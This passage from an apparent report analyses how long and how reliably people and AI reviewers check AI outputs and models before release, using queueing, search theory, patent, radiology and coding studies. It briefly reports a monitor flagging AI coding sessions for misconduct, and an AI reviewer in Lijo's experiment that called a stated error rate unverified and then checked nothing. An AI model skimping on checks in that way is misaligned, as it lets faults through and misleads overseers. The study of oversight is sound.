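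The limit on how much a model can speed up work depends on the task. If the insurer's claims handler writes a letter in ten minutes and checks a draft in three, no model can make the handler more than 3.3 times as fast. If checking takes as long as writing, the model saves no time.

OpenAI lists several reasons why its estimate may be too pessimistic. The formula doesn't account for experts improving their instructions after a failed attempt, reviewing faster with practice, or the time that firms spend checking their own employees' work. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could make the estimate too optimistic. Other experts rated the cases that GPT-5 had lost and judged roughly 3% of these failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

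The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad result. Graders agreed with each other on only 71% of GDPval comparisons, so a reviewer would accept some bad work and send some good work back to be redone.

The 404 minutes may be too high as well. The professionals reported their own times, though other experts checked them. If they overestimated by as much as the professionals in *APEX-Agents* did, the true average would be about 326 minutes, and GPT-5's speed-up would shrink from 1.12 to 1.04. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that the 2025 result is sensitive to errors in the reported times.

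Newer models have overtaken all the models in the table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Putting 84.9% into the formula with the old review time gives a speed-up of about 2.3, still well under the limit of 3.7. This estimate is generous because it counts ties as wins, and nobody has published new review times. Review time could change in either direction, since better work may be quicker to approve but its faults may take longer to find.

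OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. GDPval now has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

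### Computing and access

Computing costs little when people do the grading. Hisada and colleagues paid doctors about 860,000 yen, spent $60 on commercial models and used one of their own graphics processors for about 50 hours. That covered 26 models and more than 200,000 automated judgements.

The balance changes when the model being tested works as an agent, because each task may take hundreds of steps. One run of GPT-6 Astra on *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicts with each other on a computer, would cost an estimated $3,003 at OpenAI's list prices, or $17.46 per solved task. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, $2,502 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Flash scored 73.5 and Fable 5 scored 85.

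Testers usually need several benchmarks, and several runs of each because a model's results vary. Running ten benchmarks five times each, at $3,000 per run, would cost $150,000 for one checkpoint. A developer doesn't pay list prices to test its own model, but the tests use chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

Outside testers face the tightest limits on time and money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that larger security tests were becoming too expensive to build as they used more computing. Some testers said that developers now gave them days with a new model instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers. It accepts only a limited number of requests in a given time, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test.

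When a rate limit sets the pace of a run, a larger budget does not speed it up. The Astra run on *CLASHarness* would use about 663 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, the run would take 11 hours. If four teams shared that limit equally, each team's run would take 44 hours, most of a three-day window.

Some test materials are expensive. A company asked Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing firm EquiStamp, to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly, his firm would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing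 began. Once a flaw's details become public, it loses its value as a test because a model could look up the answer. One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself.

### Developer staff and new checkpoints

Outside testing also takes developers' time. Their staff have to create accounts, prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, answer questions, reproduce reported attacks and read the testers' findings before they are published. Developers rarely publish these hours. One engineer working on this full-time for a 20-day window puts in about 160 hours, and the total is higher if several groups test at once.

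Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that help them. He attributes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence.

Some work doesn't carry over when the developer changes the checkpoint, but building the test does, because the tasks, marking criteria and test software will work on the next checkpoint. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, took about 2,095 person-hours to develop, with contributions from four finance experts. That is a full working year for one person, not counting the runs of the agents under test.

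The new model's outputs are different, though, so people have to grade them afresh. A GDPval-style comparison would need another 1,980 gradings. Testers can choose to repeat only some of the tests, such as those closest to the change, but then they assume that the change had no effect elsewhere. Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, which is one reason testers who receive two checkpoints in a week rely on them.

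### Why a verdict takes longer than the work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, reports that the institute's quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Elapsed time exceeds working time because work waits for a busy person and some steps can't start until others finish.

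The first requirement is enough reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the insurer's agent writes 1,000 letters a day, reading them carefully takes 50 hours a day. Eight handlers with six productive hours each have only 48 hours, so they must skip some letters or read all of them slightly faster.

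Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume of work keeps growing. In Naito's model, where the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito has not calibrated the model on real institutions. It is meant for places like patent offices, where anyone can submit work. An insurer receives letters only from its own customers, so its load may grow more slowly.

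Even when there are enough reviewers, outputs wait. Suppose one expert handles cases in the order they arrive, and the cases arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest queueing model,

time in the system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

The service time is how long the expert works on a case, and utilisation is the share of time the expert is busy. The formula follows from two facts. A new case waits for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review, so its time in the system is the service time multiplied by the number of cases ahead plus one. The average number of cases in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there.

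If cases take an hour on average, a case spends an average of five hours in the system when the expert is 80% busy and 20 hours when the expert is 95% busy. Sending the expert 16% fewer cases lowers the workload from 95% to 80% and cuts the total time by three quarters. If every case took exactly an hour, the wait before review would be half as long, and the total at 95% would be 10.5 hours. If the insurer's expert is 95% busy and checks average three minutes, a letter leaves about an hour after the agent drafts it.

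The formula applies to work that arrives in a stream, such as flagged conversations for a biology specialist, questions to the developer, or customers' letters. It doesn't apply to a batch of outputs that all arrive on the first day. It explains why a manager who keeps scarce experts fully busy to save money will get slow answers from them.

Software firms have measured such delays. At most large firms, a colleague must approve a change to the code before it goes in, so the author finishes the work and then waits, much as a model developer does. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the whole process took a median of under four hours. Authors waited a median of under an hour for first comments on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. The paper cites earlier research that found median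 approval times of 14.7 to 19.8 hours on three Microsoft projects and 17.5 hours at the chipmaker AMD.

The median change at Google altered 24 lines, which a colleague can read in minutes, so most of the hours a review took were probably spent waiting. Google's reviews are fast partly because its changes are small and usually need only one reviewer. These figures predate AI coding agents, and a code change is a much smaller thing to approve than a model. A release review also involves more people and a committee, so it can be delayed at more points.

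### A review on the calendar

If a developer wants people to read 3,000 outputs at six minutes each, the reading would take 300 hours. Ten reviewers with six productive hours a day would finish in five days. This would cost about $4,500 at the rate for *LexPilot* and $14,200 at GDPval's. A two-hour training session for each reviewer would add 20 hours. The number of outputs a review needs depends on how rare the faults are.

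This leaves out disagreements. If a second person reads every output, the reading time doubles to 600 hours, spread over ten days. The doctors who graded answers for Hisada and colleagues agreed on about three quarters of the items. At that rate, 750 outputs would need a third opinion, which would take another 75 hours at six minutes each. If only two senior people can give third opinions, they will need more than six days, however many ordinary reviewers the developer hires.

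With a single reading and two days for doubtful cases, the whole review might look like this:

| Step | Working days | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reviewers | 1 | At any time |
| Set up accounts and test software | 2 | When the checkpoint arrives |
| Produce the 3,000 outputs | 1 | After set-up |
| Read the outputs | 5 | When the outputs are ready |
| Settle doubtful cases | 2 | After reading |
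| Write the report | 2 | After the doubtful cases |
| Committee meets and decides | 1 | After the report |

The earliest date for a decision depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here that chain takes 13 working days and includes everything except training, which can happen during set-up. Using twenty reviewers instead of ten would cut the reading to two and a half days and the whole review to ten and a half. The 300 hours of reading would cost the same, and the only added expense would be the extra training. No number of reviewers could bring the review below eight days, because the other steps take that long. The developer would gain more by preparing the test software in advance or settling doubtful cases while reading continues.

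A review also takes longer when one stage has to wait for another's result. In the UK institute's early plan, worrying results from the quick automated tests would trigger a standard round of one to two weeks, and worrying results from that round would trigger several weeks of expert red teaming. This saves expert hours when the early results are reassuring, but the most worrying models go through every stage, so their reviews take longest.

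Some evaluators want outside testing to start during training, according to Axios. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could already do harm at that stage. Earlier testing would also allow set-up to be finished before the final review, but reviewers would still have to produce and read outputs from the last checkpoint. If the committee in the example asked for a fix on day 13, reviewers would have to repeat those steps with the new checkpoint, and a second decision would take at least another 11 working days.

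## Does more time make a reviewer's judgement better?

Reviewers catch more faults when they have more time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and they miss some faults however long they look. Changing the time allowed per output from six minutes to three or twelve would halve or double the total reading time of a review. Most measurements of how extra time affects reviewers come from patent offices, hospitals and programming experiments. These apply only partly to release reviews, because release reviewers often look for faults that nobody has described in advance.

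### How long to spend on one output

Checking an output resembles searching an area for a lost object. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a formula from the naval search theory of the 1940s to people who check AI drafts. If a fault takes k minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V / k)

One model of review assumes that a reviewer who hasn't found a fault yet is as likely to notice it in the next minute as in any earlier one. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, the reviewer catches 63% of faults in five minutes, 86% in ten, 95% in fifteen and 98% in twenty. The reviewer therefore finds only three more faults out of every 100 in the last five minutes.

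How long to go on depends on what a missed fault costs. Suppose the base rate is q, repairing a fault takes R minutes, and a fault that slips through costs c minutes later, often of someone else's time. Each output then costs, on average,

V + q × R + q × (c − R) × exp(−V / k)

The reviewer spends V minutes on every output. Each faulty output costs at least R minutes, and a missed one costs c − R minutes more. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later trouble on average. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives exp(−V / k) = k / (q × (c − R)), so the total is lowest at

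V = k × ln(q / q*), where q* = k / (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q* is the break-even rate. If the base rate is below q*, checking costs more than it saves and the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed fault takes ten hours to undo. The break-even rate is 5 / 590, or 0.85%. At a base rate of 10%, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), about 12 minutes. The same formula gives these values for other base rates:

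| Base rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Missed faults per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

A reviewer should stop when the remaining faults are too rare to justify another minute of checking, which happens at a fault rate of 0.85% whatever the base rate. Replacing an AI model that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time therefore saves 11.5 minutes per output, but just as many faults get through. Fewer get through only once the base rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

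Making faults easier to find improves quality. If drafts came with sources or tests that cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time at a 10% base rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and reviewers would miss half as many faults.

The calculation also shows that trusting an AI model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose reviewers believe the model errs 1% of the time when it errs 10% of the time. They check for less than a minute and save about 12 minutes per output, including the repairs they no longer make, so someone who measures only working time would see an improvement. But they let through ten times as many faults, and once someone has dealt with those, each output has taken 33.5 minutes more than it needed to. Trusting the model too little by the same factor adds only about seven minutes per output.

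A reviewer can safely stop checking only if they know that the base rate is below the break-even rate. In Lijo's example, 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full check to establish this with 95% confidence.

Some of these results depend on exact assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first fault instead of reading to the end, slightly more faults get through with a better AI model (0.84% of outputs at a base rate of 2%, against 0.60% at a base rate of 30%). With other detection curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm. The formula also assumes at most one fault per output, no false alarms, and repairs that always work. The finding about trust is more robust, because a reviewer who underestimates the base rate spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and misses at least as many faults, whatever the shape of the curve.

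A release review also differs from the situation Lijo describes. An insurer's claims handler checks a letter before sending it, but a release reviewer reads a sample to learn about millions of future outputs. A missed fault therefore distorts the evidence for the release decision, and the resulting harm is much harder to measure in minutes. Time spent on one output also leaves less time for reading others, which is not in the formula.

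### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote one-page briefs with nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts per lookup, and nine lookups covered every line. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

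The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but Lijo tested only 25 faulty briefs at each level.

When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or nine, which covered every line. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. Under Lijo's formula, the reviewer would increase its effort gradually. The predicted minimum level of missed faults didn't appear either, because nine lookups left nothing unchecked.

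As predicted, the reviewer checked too little when it trusted the drafts too much. Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. On average it made 7.2 fewer lookups than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. By the stated time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it failed by not looking. When Lijo told the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

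The experiment tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, and its instructions stated the costs, which people are rarely told. It is better evidence for the arithmetic than for any claim about human reviewers.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

The largest body of evidence on people comes from the US Patent Office, which sets the hours an examiner should spend on each application based on the technology and the examiner's federal pay grade. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15%.

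Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure the effect of time. They tracked individual examiners through promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so examiners don't receive better inventions after a promotion. As an examiner's hours fell by about half, the share of applications they approved rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The overall average was 68%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work.

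Promoted examiners also have more experience, and at the top grades they no longer need a colleague's signature. But experience alone doesn't easily explain why approval rates jumped at promotions and then, at the highest grade, drifted down over the following years. Approval rates also rose on promotion to grade 12, which doesn't change the signature rules.

An approval may be correct, so Frakes and Wasserman also looked for signs of poor quality. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), they checked whether the European Patent Office, which has similar legal standards, had also approved the inventions in US drug patents. "Secondary" drug patents cover features such as the dose or the way a patient takes the drug. After a single promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that also passed in Europe fell by about 10 percentage points. In 2010 the US Patent Office gave every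 examiner two more hours per application, and the signs of validity for these patents improved. Because that change was unrelated to promotion, it strengthens the case that time was the cause.

The promotions had no such effect on patents for a drug's active ingredient. A chemical structure defines these inventions clearly and makes earlier ones easier to find, so examiners probably already had enough time. Extra time helps when a reviewer would otherwise run out of time before finishing. In a release review, it is therefore likely to help more with an open-ended judgement, such as whether a plan for evading DNA screening would work, than with a question that has a known answer.

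The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so a Patent Office examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to reject it must approve it. A shortage of time therefore skews errors toward approval. A release review has the same bias if the developer assumes that a system has no problems because reviewers reported none.

Giving reviewers more time can save more money than it costs. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) simulates doubling every examiner's hours. This would cost about $660 million a year in staff and save about $904 million. Fewer lawsuits and other challenges to patents would account for $603 million of the savings. The other $301 million would come from lower legal fees for applicants, because examiners with more time go back and forth with them less often. Without the savings in legal fees, the change would cost more than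 it saved. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the harm that invalid patents do to competitors and customers. It also relies on data from the range of hours examiners have had, and extrapolates to a doubling that nobody has tried.

### Fast and slow readers in radiology

In a small experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

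These results offer a rough check of the exponential formula. If the formula held exactly, the ratio of 6 to 16 would mean that the radiologists caught about 86% of major findings at normal speed and 62% in half the time. But counts this small fit many other curves equally well.

Studies of ordinary work show less of an effect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, researchers compared 27 CT scans whose reports contained errors with scans whose reports did not. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the scans with faulty reports and 25.0 minutes on the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The samples were small, and difficult scans both take longer and lead to more mistakes, which could hide a benefit of extra time.

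The two designs also test different things. The experiment made each radiologist read faster than usual, while the comparison used whatever pace the radiologists had chosen. A naturally quick radiologist may be as accurate as a slow one but still become less accurate when hurried. The experiment is the closer match for a release review, because an approaching launch date hurries everyone. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a related warning from the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who found that many papers on reading speed generalise from a few readers and a few scans.

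### People who check a coding agent's work

The human evidence closest to a review of AI output comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and contained a fault that the test missed in the other two. Participants were told that the test covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, all at their own pace.

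The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This gap overstates the value of looking longer, because the 10.8 minutes include repairing the fault, and people naturally keep working on a problem once they notice it. The participants were not assigned different amounts of time, so the experiment can't show how many more faults they would have caught if they had all spent ten minutes.

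Participants who missed a fault were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent faults that stayed in the code. Their confidence ratings barely changed in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen how their first three solutions had done.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants also did some checking beyond running the required test. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

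In 40 cases participants tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. In five of the 35 they didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. So a reviewer needs to think of what might be wrong, design a check that would show it, and interpret the result. More time helps with these steps only if the reviewer knows how to use it.

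Skill made a large difference. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Skill also limits how far Lijo's formula applies, since the formula implies that anyone who looks long enough finds every fault. Suppose instead that a reviewer could recognise only 60% of faults, however long they looked. With the costs in the example above and a base rate of 10%, the best checking time would be 9.8 minutes, and 4.85% of outputs would still contain a missed fault, made up of 4% with faults the reviewer couldn't recognise and 0.85% with faults that weren't worth more time to find. If a better AI model halved the base rate to 5%, the total would fall to 2.85%. A more skilled reviewer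 would also miss fewer faults.

There is less evidence on time pressure in this kind of work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before the experiment. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake, and one said they might not notice themselves doing this when busy. These are recollections and don't show how many extra faults get through.

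Evidence from one company is less alarming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and more of them approved changes without a comment. Yet the share of changes the firm later had to reverse stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes.

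Hurried review may therefore have done little damage at the firm, perhaps because automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, caught what people missed. Reversals and quick fixes are a crude measure, since a security hole can sit in working code for years before anyone finds it. The firm also had a strong reason to fix code that visibly broke, but a decision to release a model can depend on faults that nobody would notice in normal use.

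### Tired reviewers and rare faults

Giving reviewers more time per output doesn't help much if it makes their days longer. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes a study that linked busier shifts in brain and spine imaging to more mistakes. Among the errors on emergency and inpatient scans, 84% were failures of perception, where the radiologist missed something rather than seeing it and misjudging it. Busy shifts are both tiring and rushed, so the study can't show whether fatigue or hurry caused the mistakes. A developer that wants reviewers to read more slowly before a fixed date needs more reviewers or fewer outputs, to avoid tiring them with longer days.

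Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits older research on automation, which found that people monitor a reliable system less closely.

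This is a particular problem for pre-release review because serious faults are rare. Lijo cites the "low-prevalence effect", in which people searching for something uncommon often overlook it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Its size may differ for reviewers, who read transcripts rather than search images. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's coding sessions for serious misconduct. If the same share of outputs contained serious misconduct, reviewers who read 3,000 of them would meet about two cases in 300 hours.

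Even a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, and the low-prevalence effect adds to this decline. In Lijo's example, the best catch rate falls from 92% to 58% as the base rate drops from 10% to 2%, because longer checking stops being worth the effort. A developer can correct the rational decline by telling reviewers that missing a fault is very serious, but the low-prevalence effect is harder to correct by instruction because reviewers fail to notice faults they have stopped expecting.

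### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

A developer usually can't tell how many real faults its reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. It can get an estimate by mixing outputs with known faults, unmarked, into the normal workload, along with outputs known to be sound. The share of planted faults that reviewers flag is an estimate of their catch rate, and the share of sound outputs they flag is an estimate of their false alarm rate.

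Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, recommends repeating this measurement over time, because a falling catch rate is a sign of fading attention. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule an AI system with how often it is known to be wrong. Someone who never overrules a system that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing it. The planted faults may also help keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

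A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of how many faults a reviewer catches. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors, not people, checked 12 programs with planted faults and 12 clean ones. They accepted all the clean programs and found 10 of the 12 faults, a catch rate of 83% with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%. Such tests also take expert time to prepare. In this one, a human expert spent about five minutes checking each pair of programs.

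Uncertainty about the catch rate also makes the estimate of how often the AI model errs uncertain. Suppose a developer plants 30 faults among 3,000 outputs and the reviewers catch 21. Their catch rate is 70%, with an interval from 52% to 83%. If they flag 6.3% of the ordinary outputs and have a false alarm rate of 5%, as in the worked example with 1,000 outputs, the corrected fault rate is again 2%. But across the interval for the catch rate, the corrected fault rate ranges from 1.7% to 2.8%, even if the other numbers are exact. Planting 300 faults would narrow the range, but it would also make faults about six times as common as in a normal review, which would probably make the reviewers more alert.

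Planted faults can also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44 to 67% of the other kinds. The human participants in the coding experiment caught 8 to 75% of silent faults, depending on the task. An average catch rate therefore depends as much on the choice of planted faults as on the reviewers, so separate rates for each type of fault are more useful.

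Ghanem proposes checking planted faults against real ones by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI system's own faults by their miss rate on planted faults. If reviewers miss 20% of planted faults but 40% of the system's own, the ratio is 2, and the planted faults make reviewers look better than they are. Calculating the ratio requires first finding some of the system's own faults another way, for example by having specialists spend far longer on a few outputs than the normal review allows.

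The same method can show whether more time would help a particular team. Reviewers get a random mix of three-minute and six-minute limits on outputs with planted faults. If they catch 45% in three minutes, the exponential formula gives k = −3 / ln(0.55), or five minutes, and predicts that they will catch 70% in six. Suppose they catch only 55%. Then a curve that levels off fits better, and its ceiling is

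0.45² / (2 × 0.45 − 0.55) = 0.58

These reviewers would miss about 42% of the faults no matter how much time they had, so the developer would gain more from training them, or from hiring people with other expertise, than from delaying the release. Reliably telling a 55% detection rate from a 70% one takes at least a hundred planted faults at each time limit, which is more than a team can prepare during a one-week review window. The team could run the test between releases instead, on outputs from an older model.

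## When is another round of review worth it?

Another round of review is worth paying for when missed faults are expensive and the new reviewer notices things earlier reviewers didn't. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent. Real reviewers often overlook the same faults, which makes a second round less useful and a third nearly useless.

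### In sequence or in parallel

Parallel review takes as long as its slowest round, and sequential review takes as long as all the rounds combined. If biology specialists need eight days with a model, security testers five and general readers three, the review lasts eight days in parallel and 16 in sequence. Parallel rounds need all the reviewers, accounts and computing at the same time, and the developer's staff have to answer everyone's questions during that period.

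Sequential review can save reading time, because later reviewers can skip outputs that an earlier verdict has settled. It also lets the developer fix faults between rounds, so the next reviewers examine the repaired version. If neither applies, the developer gains nothing by waiting for one round to finish before starting the next.

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared inspection designs on a software project at Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections of new code to one, two or four reviewers and to one or two sessions. In some two-session inspections, the programmer had to repair the faults from the first session before the second began. In others, the programmer had to leave them unrepaired between sessions. For most designs, the median time to get through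 the review meeting was about 10 working days. For two sessions of two reviewers each, with repairs in between, it was 20. The researchers dropped that design after only four inspections because of the delay, and it had shown no clear gain over parallel sessions held in the same period.

Teams of two reviewers found as many faults as teams of four, but single reviewers found fewer. Reviewers on the same team rarely reported the same fault, so duplicated work doesn't explain why larger teams found no more. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger teams dismissed more issues at the meeting, possibly including real faults. Some dismissals are necessary, because only 13% of the issues reviewers brought to the meeting were true defects. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* that factors other than sequence and team size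 must explain the large differences between inspections.

### Combining the verdicts

Two people reviewing the same output will sometimes disagree, so the developer needs a rule for combining their verdicts. An "anyone" rule holds the output back if any reviewer flags it, while an "all" rule holds it back only if every reviewer does. A majority rule needs at least three reviewers. With arbitration, a third person decides only the outputs on which the first two disagree.

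Take two reviewers like the one in the earlier worked example, with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and suppose their mistakes are independent. Under "anyone", a fault gets through only if both miss it, and a sound output gets through only if both pass it:

missed faults: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

false alarms: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

Under "all", the reviewers stop a fault only if both catch it, and hold back a sound output only if both wrongly flag it:

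missed faults: 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 51%

false alarms: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The table applies each rule to 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty.

| Rule | Faults missed | Sound outputs held | Readings in parallel | Readings in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 49 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, "anyone" | 1.8 | 96 | 2,000 | 1,937 |
| Two reviewers, "all" | 10.2 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,063 |
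| Three reviewers, majority | 4.3 | 7 | 3,000 | 2,102 |
| Two reviewers and an arbiter who is always right | 1.8 | 2 | Not applicable | 2,102 |

The "all" rule, which blocks an output only if both reviewers flag it, adds little reading when the reviewers work in sequence. The second reviewer reads only the 63 outputs the first flagged, for an average of 1.06 readings per output. False alarms fall from 49 to 2, but four more faults get through than with a single reviewer.

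Under the "anyone" rule, the second reviewer can skip only the 6.3% of outputs that the first has already flagged. If the rounds run one after the other, the developer still pays for 1.94 readings per output and has to wait for both rounds, so it may as well run them in parallel.

Arbitration by a third reviewer of equal skill gives the same results as a majority of three, but only about 10% of outputs need the third reading because the first two reviewers agree on the rest. A more expert arbiter does better. One who was always right would miss as few faults as the "anyone" rule and raise as few false alarms as the "all" rule, but would still not see the faults that both reviewers missed.

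The 10% figure depends on reviewers agreeing on what counts as a fault. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), two people independently reviewed 144 records of AI-written marketing content without knowing which version of the system had produced them. They had 129 large disagreements over scores and 120 over whether an item broke a rule. A third reviewer, who didn't see the earlier scores, then had to assess 201 disputed candidates.

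The "anyone" rule holds back an output if any reviewer flags it, while the "all" rule does so only if every reviewer flags it. Per 1,000 outputs, the "anyone" rule catches 8.4 more faults but also holds back 93 more sound outputs. It is therefore the better rule if missing a fault does more than about 11 times as much harm as holding back a sound output.

The same choice arises for a whole model when several external evaluators report on it. If ten evaluators each had a 5% chance of mistakenly raising a serious concern, and one concern were enough to hold the release, the developer would hold about 40% of sound models.

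### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The theory behind these rules comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985), which considers organisations that have to accept good projects and reject bad ones, using people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, another firm can accept a project that the first rejected. Hierarchies reject more good projects than polyarchies but accept fewer bad ones.

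A reviewer who flags an output is rejecting it, so the "anyone" rule is a hierarchy and the "all" rule is a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also calculated how many evaluations each design needs. If each level of a hierarchy approves a share p of what it sees, the first level reads everything, the second reads p, the third reads p², and so on. With n levels, the expected number of readings per project is

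1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

In a polyarchy, each additional reviewer sees only what all the earlier ones rejected, so 1 − p replaces p in the sum. When reviewers approve nearly everything, as they do when most outputs are sound, a polyarchy therefore costs much less than a hierarchy.

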